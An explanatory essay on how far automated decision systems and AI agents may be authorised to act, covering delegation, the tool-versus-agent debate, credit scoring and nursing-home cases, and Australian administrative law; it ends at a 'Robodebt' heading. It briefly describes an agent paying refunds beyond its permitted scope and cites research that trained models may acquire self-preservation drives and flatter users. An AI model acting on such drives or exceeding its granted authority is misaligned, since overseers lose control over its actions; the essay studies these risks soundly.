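# Limits on the Authority Granted to Automated Decision-Making Systems

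## What it means to give a machine authority to decide

An automated decision-making system is software that makes a decision, or produces the output a decision is based on, with little or no human involvement. Banks use them to approve credit, employers use them to sort job applicants, and governments use them to determine who qualifies for a benefit. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, applies the term to systems that follow pre-written rules as well as those that use artificial intelligence. Laws, internal company rules and technical controls all limit what these systems may decide, and each depends on a distinction between what a system can do and what somebody has allowed it to do.

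### Systems that learn and systems that act

A learning system is an automated system whose rules come from data and may change as new data arrive. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes a typical case. A bank has the transaction records of past borrowers and knows which of them repaid. A machine-learning algorithm searches those records for patterns associated with repayment and produces a model, which is software that takes a new applicant's records and returns the probability that this person will repay. The bank's system then uses that probability to decide whether to lend. Managers chose an objective, such as long-term profit, and developers turned it into something a computer could maximise, but the algorithm, rather than anyone at the bank, produced the rule that separates good risks from bad ones.

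An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, running commands or making payments. Most current agents consist of a language model connected to tools, so that the model's output can change a database or move money. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) argues that the model should be assessed together with its "harness" (the surrounding software that supplies tools, handles passwords and runs approval steps), the environment in which the actions take effect, and the person or institution that delegates the task. A model that is harmless in one harness can be dangerous in another.

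Agents of this kind are now ordinary consumer products. OpenAI introduced its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and in December opened them to $20-a-month subscribers. ChatGPT, which hosts them, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). A Dot has its own computer in the cloud and acts without waiting for a prompt. With the user's permission it can sign in to websites, and subscribers in the United States can let it pay for purchases, though the user confirms every payment. Businesses also use agents that write, test and deploy code. Visa and OpenAI have said that their joint payment system could eventually let coding agents buy computing power, as Axios reported in *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). When software only produced text, a person usually decided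 whether to act on it. An agent can act itself, so somebody has to settle beforehand what it may do.

### What a system can do and what it may do

A system's authority is what it has the right to do because someone entitled to grant that right has done so. This is distinct from its capability, which is what it is technically able to do.

A shop might use an AI agent that can read customers' order histories, estimate how likely a refund request is to be fraudulent, and issue payments. The head of customer service has permitted it only to read orders and estimate fraud. Staff look at the estimate and decide whether to pay. But the login that the shop's technicians gave the agent works for the whole payment system, so the agent could refund a customer $60 for a broken kettle without staff approval. That refund would be unauthorised even if the shop owed the customer the money.

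A system can also do damage while staying within its authority if the person who granted that authority set the limits badly. Bucci and Lu make this point in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops technical standards for digital identity. Suppose the shop later lets the agent pay any refund under $50 but forgets to limit the number of refunds per customer. A fraudster could then collect forty refunds, costing the shop up to $2,000, and the agent would have had authority to make every payment.

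The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses both "authority" and "capabilities" to mean the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. This shorthand is harmless where the permissions match exactly what the organisation meant to allow, but in the shop, the login permits more than that. A few pages later, IMDA needs the distinction between authority and capability when it lists "unauthorised actions" as a risk separate from "erroneous actions". Its example is an agent that goes ahead without the human approval that company policy requires.

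Organizations are used to human staff being able to do more than they are authorized to do, and can mostly manage it. A bookkeeper who knows the company's bank password does not take it as permission to spend. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that a person entrusted with power is permitted to use it for fewer purposes than it could serve. Professional norms and the prospect of dismissal help keep people within those limits. Software has only the controls that someone builds, and Bucci and Lu warn that without them it will act up to the limit of what it can do.

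A system also does not gain authority by becoming more capable. Zhu and Cai note that a model that reasons well may have no authority to act, while a weak model may hold broad credentials. If the refund agent's fraud estimates improve, the shop has a better reason to let it pay refunds, but the agent's authority does not change until somebody at the shop decides to let it.

### The parts of a grant of authority

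Delegation occurs when a person or body lets another party, here a machine, exercise part of its authority. Lawyers use the word more narrowly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American common law on people who act for others, treats computer programs as instruments of the persons who use them, incapable "at present" of being agents in the legal sense. Kolt reports that some scholars dispute this position and a significant number agree with it. The wider sense applies whichever side is right, because it describes only who has let the software do what.

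A complete grant settles six matters. In the shop's case it might run as follows:

- **Who grants it:** the head of customer service, who has authority from the company over refunds.
- **What it covers:** reading orders and estimating fraud, for refund requests only.
- **When the system must ask:** before any payment.
- **Who approves:** the member of the refunds team on duty.
- **Who answers for the result:** the head of customer service.
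- **How it ends:** after six months, or earlier if the head of customer service withdraws it.

The grantor matters because a machine has no authority of its own. Bucci and Lu trace any authority it exercises to a person or organisation that holds it through a role, a contract or a law. Nobody can therefore pass on more authority than they have, so *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that log in to a user's online accounts, limits such an agent to the rights the user already has in the account. Inside a company the chain is longer, because a board delegates to managers, who delegate to front-line staff. Caetano and colleagues observe that automation replaces the front-line staff with developers and the systems they build. Those developers may know little about the business, yet they turn a manager's general instruction into a precise objective, and the meaning of the grant can change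 in the process without anyone having decided to change it.

The scope of a delegation is the actions, resources, amounts and time it covers. Scope can be explicit, as in a credential or written policy, or implicit, when the software infers it from an instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) contrasts scoped delegation with unscoped delegation, which gives an agent a general power that it can reuse on its next task. The refund agent's login is unscoped. A grant should also state whether the agent may hand work to other agents. According to Kolt, common law usually lets a human agent appoint a subagent only if the principal (the person for whom the agent acts) appears to consent, or in an emergency when the agent cannot reach the principal. AI agents can create subagents as a routine step in a task, so the shop needs to state whether its agent may do this.

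Authorisation is a person's approval of a particular action, or class of actions, before it happens. IMDA describes arrangements that range from approval of every action, to approval only of critical steps such as a payment above a set amount, to no approval but an audit afterwards. One company can use several of these for the same software. Dayos, a Singapore automation firm whose case IMDA reports, scored each type of internal IT request by the harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, its agent acts without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) also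 takes reversibility into account, and calls for stricter controls on sending an external email than on drafting one.

The person who approves need not be the person who granted the authority, and may have less power than the job title suggests. The EDPS cites the algorithm that the exams regulator Ofqual used to set school grades in 2020. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it.

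Departments can easily leave responsibility for the result to one another. Caetano and colleagues write that managers may feel they do not understand the system well enough to answer for it, while developers do not see why they should answer for business decisions. They advise that a manager who has developers or an outside vendor build a system remains accountable. The shop's customers delegated nothing to the agent, and Zhu and Cai argue that people in this position need their own ways to learn about a decision, contest it and obtain a remedy.

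Revocation is the withdrawal of authority already granted. *Delegation Rights* states that it should disable the agent's credentials and stop its pending actions, while letting the user keep the underlying account. However, a shop might withdraw an agent's power to pay just as a payment is going out. Bucci and Lu regard some overlap like this as unavoidable, so the rules should specify in advance whether actions under way may finish. Stopping an agent is also separate from deleting what it has stored. According to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, users of Dots can stop a task but must delete the whole Dot to clear what it has retained about them.

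### Why rules for human delegates do not carry over unchanged

Organisations have delegated decisions to people for centuries, and many of the rules they use also work for software, at least in outline. But those rules rely on some unwritten assumptions about people.

Under the *Restatement*, a human agent must reasonably interpret what the principal wants, and must sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt considers an AI agent whose user tells it to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which site to use, what to sell and how to market it. A person would fill those gaps using unstated knowledge of what the user would never accept. A person also notices when something is absurd. A bank manager will query an implausible income on a loan form, but Caetano and colleagues point out that an automated system needs a specific check to do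 so. The EDPS adds that a system may register high uncertainty and still proceed if its designers gave it no way to hand the case to a person.

Caetano and colleagues were writing in 2022, before language-model agents, and their view that machines lack common sense now looks too sweeping. A current agent can question an odd request. OpenAI says that its Dots have become "better at knowing when to follow through and when to check in" (quoted in PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users*, 2026). But developers adjust this behaviour from one version to the next, and a shop cannot presume it as it would with a new employee. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference", from the study of organisations, for the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that in present AI systems this zone includes nearly everything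 that does not trigger a safety rule. When one agent passes work to another, which passes it to a third, a small misunderstanding can reach the last agent without any of them objecting.

Software also repeats its mistakes. A clerk who misreads the shop's returns policy will issue some wrong refunds before a colleague notices. A refund agent with the same mistake and the authority to pay would repeat it on every claim that fitted. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, repeated a mistake on a large scale without using a learning system. The government compared tax records with welfare records on the assumption that people earned their income evenly across the year, which was often untrue. Officials had previously reviewed a selection of the mismatches by hand, but the new system sent out letters automatically and raised a debt against anyone who failed to reply. The government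 eventually agreed to repay more than A$750 million and to cancel over A$1.7 billion in outstanding debts.

Human staff are inconsistent and get tired, whereas a developer can correct a program once for all later cases. The difficulty is finding the error quickly. Caetano and colleagues note that organisations often check human decisions after a delay, or check only a small sample. This may be adequate when each clerk makes different mistakes at a modest pace, but it is a poor way to catch one mistake that affects every customer at once.

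Finally, software bears no penalty. Kolt finds that rewards, supervision and punishment, the usual ways to keep a human delegate in line, don't transfer easily to software. A bonus doesn't motivate a program that has no use for money. Human supervision is expensive when the program works faster than people can follow. One could try to build an agent that cares about its own resources, but its interests might then conflict with its user's, which is the problem the law of agency tries to contain. Many failures of AI agents also come from a lack of competence, which fines can't fix. The shop can prevent the next bad payment by switching its refund agent off, but this doesn't deter the agent, so any penalty has to fall on the people and companies that build it, grant it authority or put it to work.

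## Systems that may study and advise but not act

The head of customer service at the shop let the refund agent read orders and estimate fraud, but left payment to staff. Many organisations divide the work this way, with software analysing the data and a person acting on the results. The arrangement appeals because a wrong estimate does little harm until somebody relies on it. But it works only if the software can get the information it needs without acting, and if the people it advises still judge for themselves.

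### Four stages from information to action

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers a way to decide which parts of a task to automate and how far. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the refund agent, the choices look like this:

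| Stage | Little automation | Much automation | What the shop allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Staff look up each order | The agent retrieves the customer's full history for every claim | Much |
| Analysing it | Staff read the history and judge it | The agent returns a probability of fraud | Much |
| Selecting a decision | Staff choose between refund, replacement and refusal | The agent chooses | None |
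| Carrying it out | Staff enter the payment | The agent pays | None |

The paper drew on an older ten-point scale of automation by Sheridan and William Verplank. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. Higher up it lists the options, then narrows them to a few, then recommends one. At level five it carries out its recommendation if a person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to object and then goes ahead. At level ten it decides everything and ignores the person. The difference between levels five and six matters when nobody is paying attention. If the member of staff is at lunch, a level-five system holds a refund it has recommended until they return, while a level-six system pays it once the time to object runs out.

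The stages also affect one another. If the refund agent picks out three of a customer's forty orders for staff to look at, it shapes their decision even though it has no formal part in it. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them. They wanted designers to check first whether people would become overloaded, lose track of the situation, trust the machine too readily or lose their skills, and then to consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

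### The case for stopping before action

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which researched the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting systems that only give advice. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

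Karnofsky called such software a "tool" and contrasted it with an "agent". Both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. A tool then reports the calculation to the user, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always make software report instead of act, even for an AI with general intelligence. He also thought a tool would be far safer, because a program with no goal of its own would have no reason to trick anybody.

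He had conventional software in mind, where a programmer writes the instructions. Language models get their behaviour from training, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that training can produce goals that no designer specified. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers that people like, which can teach it to flatter people. Such a model could slant its answers even if answering were all it could do. If so, developers have to change the training as well as remove the executing step.

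In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative they call a "Scientist AI". They divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the means to act on the world) and goal-directedness. They think the dangers they describe require all three, so removing any one would prevent most of the ways in which people could lose control of an AI. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the affordances to reporting probabilities, and tries to avoid goals altogether. They restrict both affordances and goals as a precaution, because agency comes in degrees.

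Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped to found modern AI, launched a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to build such a system, as TIME reported in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. In the design that LawZero has since published, software labels most of the text in the training data as somebody's claim. The sentence "AI will never surpass humans" enters the data as a claim by a particular writer, while direct measurements and proved statements enter as facts. A predictor then learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given the data and a context. Its training depends only on this fixed body of data, and developers never reward it for what happened after somebody used one of its predictions. The LawZero team calls this property "consequence invariance".

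If the wider system needs to act, separate code proposes the action and the predictor estimates the harm. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a program that proposes to install a software patch. The code compares the odds of harm with and without the action, and blocks the action if the logarithm of their ratio exceeds a threshold. If the patch raises the chance of an outage from 1% to 2%, the odds roughly double, from 1:99 to 2:98, and the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 0.70. A threshold of 0.5 would block the patch and a threshold of 1 would allow it, so whoever sets the threshold decides how much risk is acceptable.

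Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors are rare among the possible ones, and training does not favour them. The proof does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or hazards that the data contain too little information to recognise. It also assumes a reliable way to separate claims from facts. The team has listed the requirements for such a method but has not yet finished an algorithm that meets them.

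The proof does not cover larger systems that act on the predictor's output either. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges this and adds that the organisation is now working on "agentic extensions". Somebody else could build such a system without much trouble. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking the predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, has other software carry out each answer, and feeds the results back in. This changes only the harness around the predictor, so a company that wants a system only to advise has to control the harness too.

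### Why systems that act may win out

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the best-known reply to Karnofsky. Gwern argues that systems allowed to act will be more useful than systems that only advise, and will also become more intelligent, so people who insist on advice alone will lose out to people who let their systems act.

Systems that only advise may be less useful than systems that act, partly because waiting for a person slows them down. If a person's check takes up half the time needed for each financial trade, even infinitely fast software can only double the rate of trading, and the check accounts for a larger share of the delay as the software gets faster. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where human players consult chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players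 were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People also usually want a result more than advice, as when a driver asks for a route but would rather just be at the destination.

The argument about intelligence begins with the observation that an agent can do anything a tool can do, because it can always choose not to act, and can do more when acting helps. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to hold back. An agent can also choose what to learn from. For example, a researcher comparing several treatments can assign more patients to those whose effects are proving hard to measure, which can be more efficient than splitting patients evenly by 50% or more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, had made the related point before the exchange that an AI needs goals to decide what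 to find out and how to think about it.

The market has largely developed as Gwern expected. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* treats Karnofsky's view, that general AI would work as a tool by default, as a prediction we can now check. That view looked reasonable for a few years after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, because the leading systems mostly produced text for people to read. Companies have since turned to selling agents such as Dots, but users still check payments, so companies have not handed over all four stages at once.

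Gwern's argument about intelligence also depends on a very broad meaning of "action", which includes a model's choice of which part of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, and which stored examples to train on. These choices can make a system more intelligent without affecting anyone's money or medical care. A company could allow them all and still forbid the system to act on the outside world. Only the last item on Gwern's list, interaction with the environment, is a reason to loosen that limit. Competition explains why companies hand over authority but does not show that they should. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the process.

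### Learning that requires action

Some things can't be learned from existing data. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it lends only to applicants whose estimated chance of repayment is above 90%, and its model estimates 80% for people who have recently moved to the country and have short credit records, when in fact 95% of them would repay. The bank turns them all down, so it never gets the records that would correct the estimate. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and collecting more records from accepted customers does not solve it. The refund agent has the same problem, because staff who refuse a claim seldom learn whether the customer was honest.

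The bank could test its model by lending to some of the people the model would reject. Out of 50 such loans, it should expect about ten defaults if the model is right and two or three if the true repayment rate is 95%, a large enough difference to be informative. Computer scientists call acting partly to learn "exploration". But if the model is right, the bank will have left about ten people with debts they can't pay in order to improve its estimates, and some of them may never know they were part of an experiment.

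Karnofsky considered the objection that gathering data is itself something an agent does. He answers in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* that a tool takes its existing data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can identify which data and why, and people can decide whether to collect them. Bengio and colleagues similarly claim that, in science, a system could use its probabilities to design an experiment that people then carry out. At the bank, the software could report that its estimates are least certain for recent arrivals and propose the 50 loans. A credit committee would decide who was eligible and how much the bank could afford to lose, and loan officers would make the loans.

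This answer is right that the system can learn about repayment from loans somebody else makes, but learning this way is slower. The most efficient experiments adjust after every result, and they lose much of their advantage if each adjustment has to wait for a committee. The bank could instead approve the whole experiment in advance, with a limit on losses, and let the software pick each borrower. That may well be sensible, but the software would then have authority to make loans within a set scope and would no longer only advise. Karnofsky expected something like this to happen gradually, as people stopped reviewing particular kinds of data collection that had proved reliable.

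Even reading existing data may need permission. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation must have a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, before it processes anyone's personal data. It must collect the data for specified purposes, avoid using them in ways incompatible with those purposes, and process only what is necessary. A bank that holds customers' payment records to run their accounts therefore can't assume that it may also use those records to train a lending model. Other ways of gathering data affect people more directly. If the refund agent emails a customer to ask for a photograph of the broken kettle, it has acted on the outside world before anyone has decided about the refund, so the shop should specify whether the agent may send such requests.

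### When advice becomes the decision

The other weak point is that the shop's staff, who have the right to reject the refund agent's estimate, may never do so on a busy day. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, describes this situation by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided.

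In their model, a principal has the right to choose among several projects, and an adviser can recommend one. Each may or may not find out which projects are good. If the principal finds out, she chooses for herself. If only the adviser finds out, the principal follows the recommendation, because their interests overlap enough to make this better than doing nothing. If neither finds out, no project goes ahead. The adviser therefore has real authority when only the adviser finds out. If the principal finds out with probability E and the adviser with probability e, this happens with probability (1 − E)e.

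Suppose a shop employee handles 200 refund claims a day and has time to investigate 20 of them properly, so E is 0.10. The agent now also recommends whether to pay, and has enough information to do so for 95% of claims, so e is 0.95. The agent's real authority is 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855. On an average day it settles 171 of the 200 claims, even though a person approves every payment. The employee decides 20 claims independently, and for the other nine neither has enough information to decide.

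Better software makes little difference to this result. If the agent could give a sound recommendation on every claim, its share would rise only from 0.855 to 0.90. If the shop hired enough staff to look into half of the claims, the agent's share would fall to 0.475. Aghion and Tirole saw a reason for managers to limit how closely they check human advisers, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled makes less effort to find good projects. This reason largely disappears with software, because the prospect of being overruled does not discourage it.

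The formula measures control, not harm. If the agent and the staff would have agreed on nearly all of the 171 claims, the shop may be content. The model also assumes that a principal who knows better will act on that knowledge.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

The EU's Court of Justice considered the division between adviser and decision-maker in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sends this score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to delete some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only provided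 information and that the lenders made the decisions.

The answer mattered because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and people subject to such decisions have a right to information about the logic behind them. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this protection if only the lender made the decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score to OQ. The lender would have to, but could not, because SCHUFA had never told it how the score worked.

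The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that treating the score as only a preparatory step would let companies circumvent Article 22. The National Law Review notes that the court rejected SCHUFA's view that any harm came from the lenders' independent decisions. The score could therefore count as the decision even though the lender held what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority.

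The ruling depends heavily on the fact that a low score led lenders to refuse "in almost all cases". The judges took this from the German court's description, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* adds that the German court had framed its question in a way that suggested the score was decisive. Later courts have had to decide whether this is true of other lenders, and they have not all reached the same result.

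In March 2025, the regional court in Bamberg inferred from SCHUFA's commercial use of the score and from banks' letters that the score was clearly a determining factor, even if not the only one. That November, the administrative court in Wiesbaden held that SCHUFA must explain the factors and weights behind one consumer's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. But in a Bavarian case published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the court dismissed a claim against a scoring company and held that the company did not have to explain its algorithm where there was no automated decision under Article 22. Austria's highest administrative court, the VwGH (2026), likewise requires an actual automated decision with a significant effect on the person, not just the possibility of one.

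Because the test is based on real authority, the same score can be a decision when one lender uses it and advice when another does. This is awkward because the agency may not know how much weight each lender gives its scores, and a rejected applicant is even less likely to know.

### Predicted stays in nursing homes

A dispute in the United States shows how an employer can give a prediction real authority even when its staff know a case well. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide the government's health coverage for older people. Many pay for a patient's nursing home stay after hospital, and someone has to decide when the payments should end. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long a stay each patient would need by comparing the patient with records of earlier ones.

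Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated the algorithm in *Denied by AI* (2023). They described the case of an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer, which also used naviHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she was still in severe pain and could not dress herself. More than a year later, a federal judge found that the insurer should have paid for further weeks of treatment.

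STAT's later reporting, in November 2023, is better evidence of how much control the algorithm had than one bad outcome, since doctors misjudge recoveries too. Ross and Herman found from internal documents and interviews with former employees that naviHealth had told its case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction, and had narrowed the target to 1% in 2023. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Former employees said that staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even if the patient qualified for more care.

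Aghion and Tirole's assumption about an informed principal fails here. A case manager who had read the notes and spoken to the nurses might know that a patient could not yet walk to the bathroom, but that knowledge would make little difference if extending the stay put the case manager's job at risk. Neither more time for each case nor better training would help.

UnitedHealth replied that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It described nH Predict as a guide that helps care providers and families plan, and said that physicians made the denials under Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Both this and STAT's account could be true, because a physician may sign every denial while the prediction determines which cases reach the physician and when.

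Patients' families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* that the company had used the algorithm in place of physicians' judgement. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith proceed. According to the plan's documents for members, clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The ruling did not settle whether they had done so. A physician's signature on each denial would be weak evidence that they had. Records of how often physicians departed from the algorithm's predicted date, and of what happened to staff who asked them to do so, would be much better evidence.

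## How a public body may lawfully let a machine decide

In the nursing home dispute, the plan's documents set out who was supposed to make coverage decisions, and for a government agency, legislation does this. An agency has only the powers that the law gives it, and a statute usually gives each power to a named office-holder, such as a minister or the Commissioner of Taxation. The office-holder may let somebody else use the power only as far as the law allows. If the wrong person uses it, a court can set aside even a sensible decision.

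An agency may therefore automate a decision only if the law lets a computer stand in for the official and the computer applies a rule that the official could lawfully have applied. Australian agencies have had trouble with both requirements, first over a tax letter and then, far more seriously, in the Robodebt scheme.

### Officials who decide in a minister's name

Long before computers, courts recognised that office-holders could not make all their decisions personally. During the Second World War, British officials requisitioned a factory belonging to a food company called Carltona. The regulations let the Commissioners of Works do this if it appeared to them to be necessary or expedient. The Commissioners never met to discuss it. A senior civil servant considered the matter and signed the letter, and Carltona objected that the Commissioners had not made the decision themselves.

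The Court of Appeal rejected the objection in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform each one personally, so a decision an official makes for a minister counts as the minister's own. The safeguard is that ministers must answer to Parliament if they leave an important matter to someone too junior. Australia's High Court later accepted similar reasoning for a deputy commissioner of taxation, who is not a minister. The principle does not apply if a statute requires a personal decision. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s because the Secretary of State had not personally considered whether to detain him.

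Decisions are usually automated because there are so many of them, so part of this reasoning suits software well, but the rest does not. The civil servant in *Carltona* looked at the circumstances and formed a view about whether the government needed the factory, whereas a program that applies rules forms no view. A minister can also choose an official for their experience, question them about a particular case and discipline them for a bad decision, but cannot do the same with a program. The people who wrote the program may work for an outside contractor, and the principle generally covers only a department's own staff.

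When the law prescribes a calculation, it is convincing to say that the officials who approve a program's rules have made the decisions in advance, and that the program is a tool like a calculator. This argument is less convincing when the law requires somebody to consider the individual case, because nobody has seen that case when the officials approve the rules.

### A letter that was not a decision

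In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered what counts as deciding. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 by the end of January. According to the letter, this figure included the interest. He paid, and the office later told him that he still owed interest. A tax officer had typed some details into a system that produced letters from a template, and had not checked the letter before it went out.

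Two of the three judges held that the office had made no decision to waive the interest. In their view, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so the office could still pursue it.

Justice Kerr dissented, writing that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static". He thought the law had to recognise that technology now allows some or all of a decision to occur without human thought. An ordinary person who received such a letter would take it as the office's decision and might rearrange their finances around it, as Mr Pintarich had. Kerr thought it would undermine good administration if an agency could disown the letter by pointing to what an officer had or had not thought.

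The majority's test is reasonable for a clerical accident, because the public should not necessarily lose money when somebody picks the wrong template. But it produces strange results for a system that runs without an officer. If no person reaches a conclusion, the agency has arguably decided nothing, and someone the system rejects may have no decision to challenge. The High Court declined to hear an appeal, so the majority's view stands unless a statute provides otherwise.

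### Statutes that put the computer in the official's place

Many Australian statutes do provide otherwise. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, which Parliament added in 2001, lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. Lawyers call this a deeming provision, because it requires everyone to treat something as true whether or not it is. It removes the difficulty in *Pintarich*, since nobody needs to find a mental process behind a decision that the statute attributes to an official.

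The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of primary legislation with provisions authorising automation, in fields including social services, migration, biosecurity, aged care and veterans' entitlements. Parliament added these provisions one at a time over more than two decades. Some only authorise the use of a computer, while recent ones tend to add safeguards. An agency needs no such provision for routine office work, such as sorting a minister's letters, because this exercises no statutory power.

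A deeming provision settles who made a decision, but not which decisions are suitable for a computer. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor evaluative latitude. Discretion (*Ermessen*) is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met. For example, an authority may be allowed, but not required, to order an owner to demolish an illegal building. Evaluative latitude (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) is room for judgement about whether a condition is met at all. Examiners have it when they mark a state examination, and courts largely defer to their marks.

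The German exclusion in section 35a is a general rule, and more specific federal legislation can depart from it. The tax and social security codes have their own provisions, which permit automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer who thinks the standard treatment does not fit can create such a reason by writing an explanation in a free-text field on the tax return. Other countries set different limits. France's Constitutional Council has barred agencies from relying solely on algorithms that revise their own rules, and Canada varies its requirements with a system's likely impact.

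### Where a fixed rule ends

Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) illustrate the distinction between rules and discretion with two imagined benefits in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission by the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. The first benefit goes to anyone whom a particular database lists as an Australian citizen. A computer could look for the name faster than a clerk and at least as accurately. The second goes to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. Someone has to judge how likely each person is to become poor, and two careful officials could disagree.

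An agency could turn the second benefit into the first by setting a threshold, such as savings below A$5,000. This would be consistent, but it would treat a person with A$4,000 and a secure job as needier than a person with A$6,000 who is about to lose their home. Parliament gives officials discretion largely so they can deal with cases like these. Under long-established administrative law, an official with discretion may follow a policy but must remain willing to make an exception. Brennan and colleagues quote the New South Wales Ombudsman's view that a system will be unlawful if it stops an administrator from exercising genuine discretion.

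Some decisions are worded as judgements but can be made by applying a rule. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disability, must not pay a claim unless the chief executive is "satisfied" that it arrived within the time limit. Although satisfaction is a state of mind, only one conclusion is reasonable once the dates of the support and the claim are known, and a program can reach it by comparing the dates.

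A provision about losing contact with a participant is harder to classify. The NDIS may suspend a person's plan after "reasonable attempts" to reach them, which originally required judgement. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) explains how Parliament then made this more definite. Staff must make at least five attempts, with three to four months between the first and the last, and attempts do not count while the person is in hospital or homeless. A computer could count the calls and check the dates. But a log of unanswered calls looks the same whether the person is ignoring them or has lost their home, so applying the rule can depend on a fact missing from the agency's records, and somebody may have to visit to find out.

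### Robodebt

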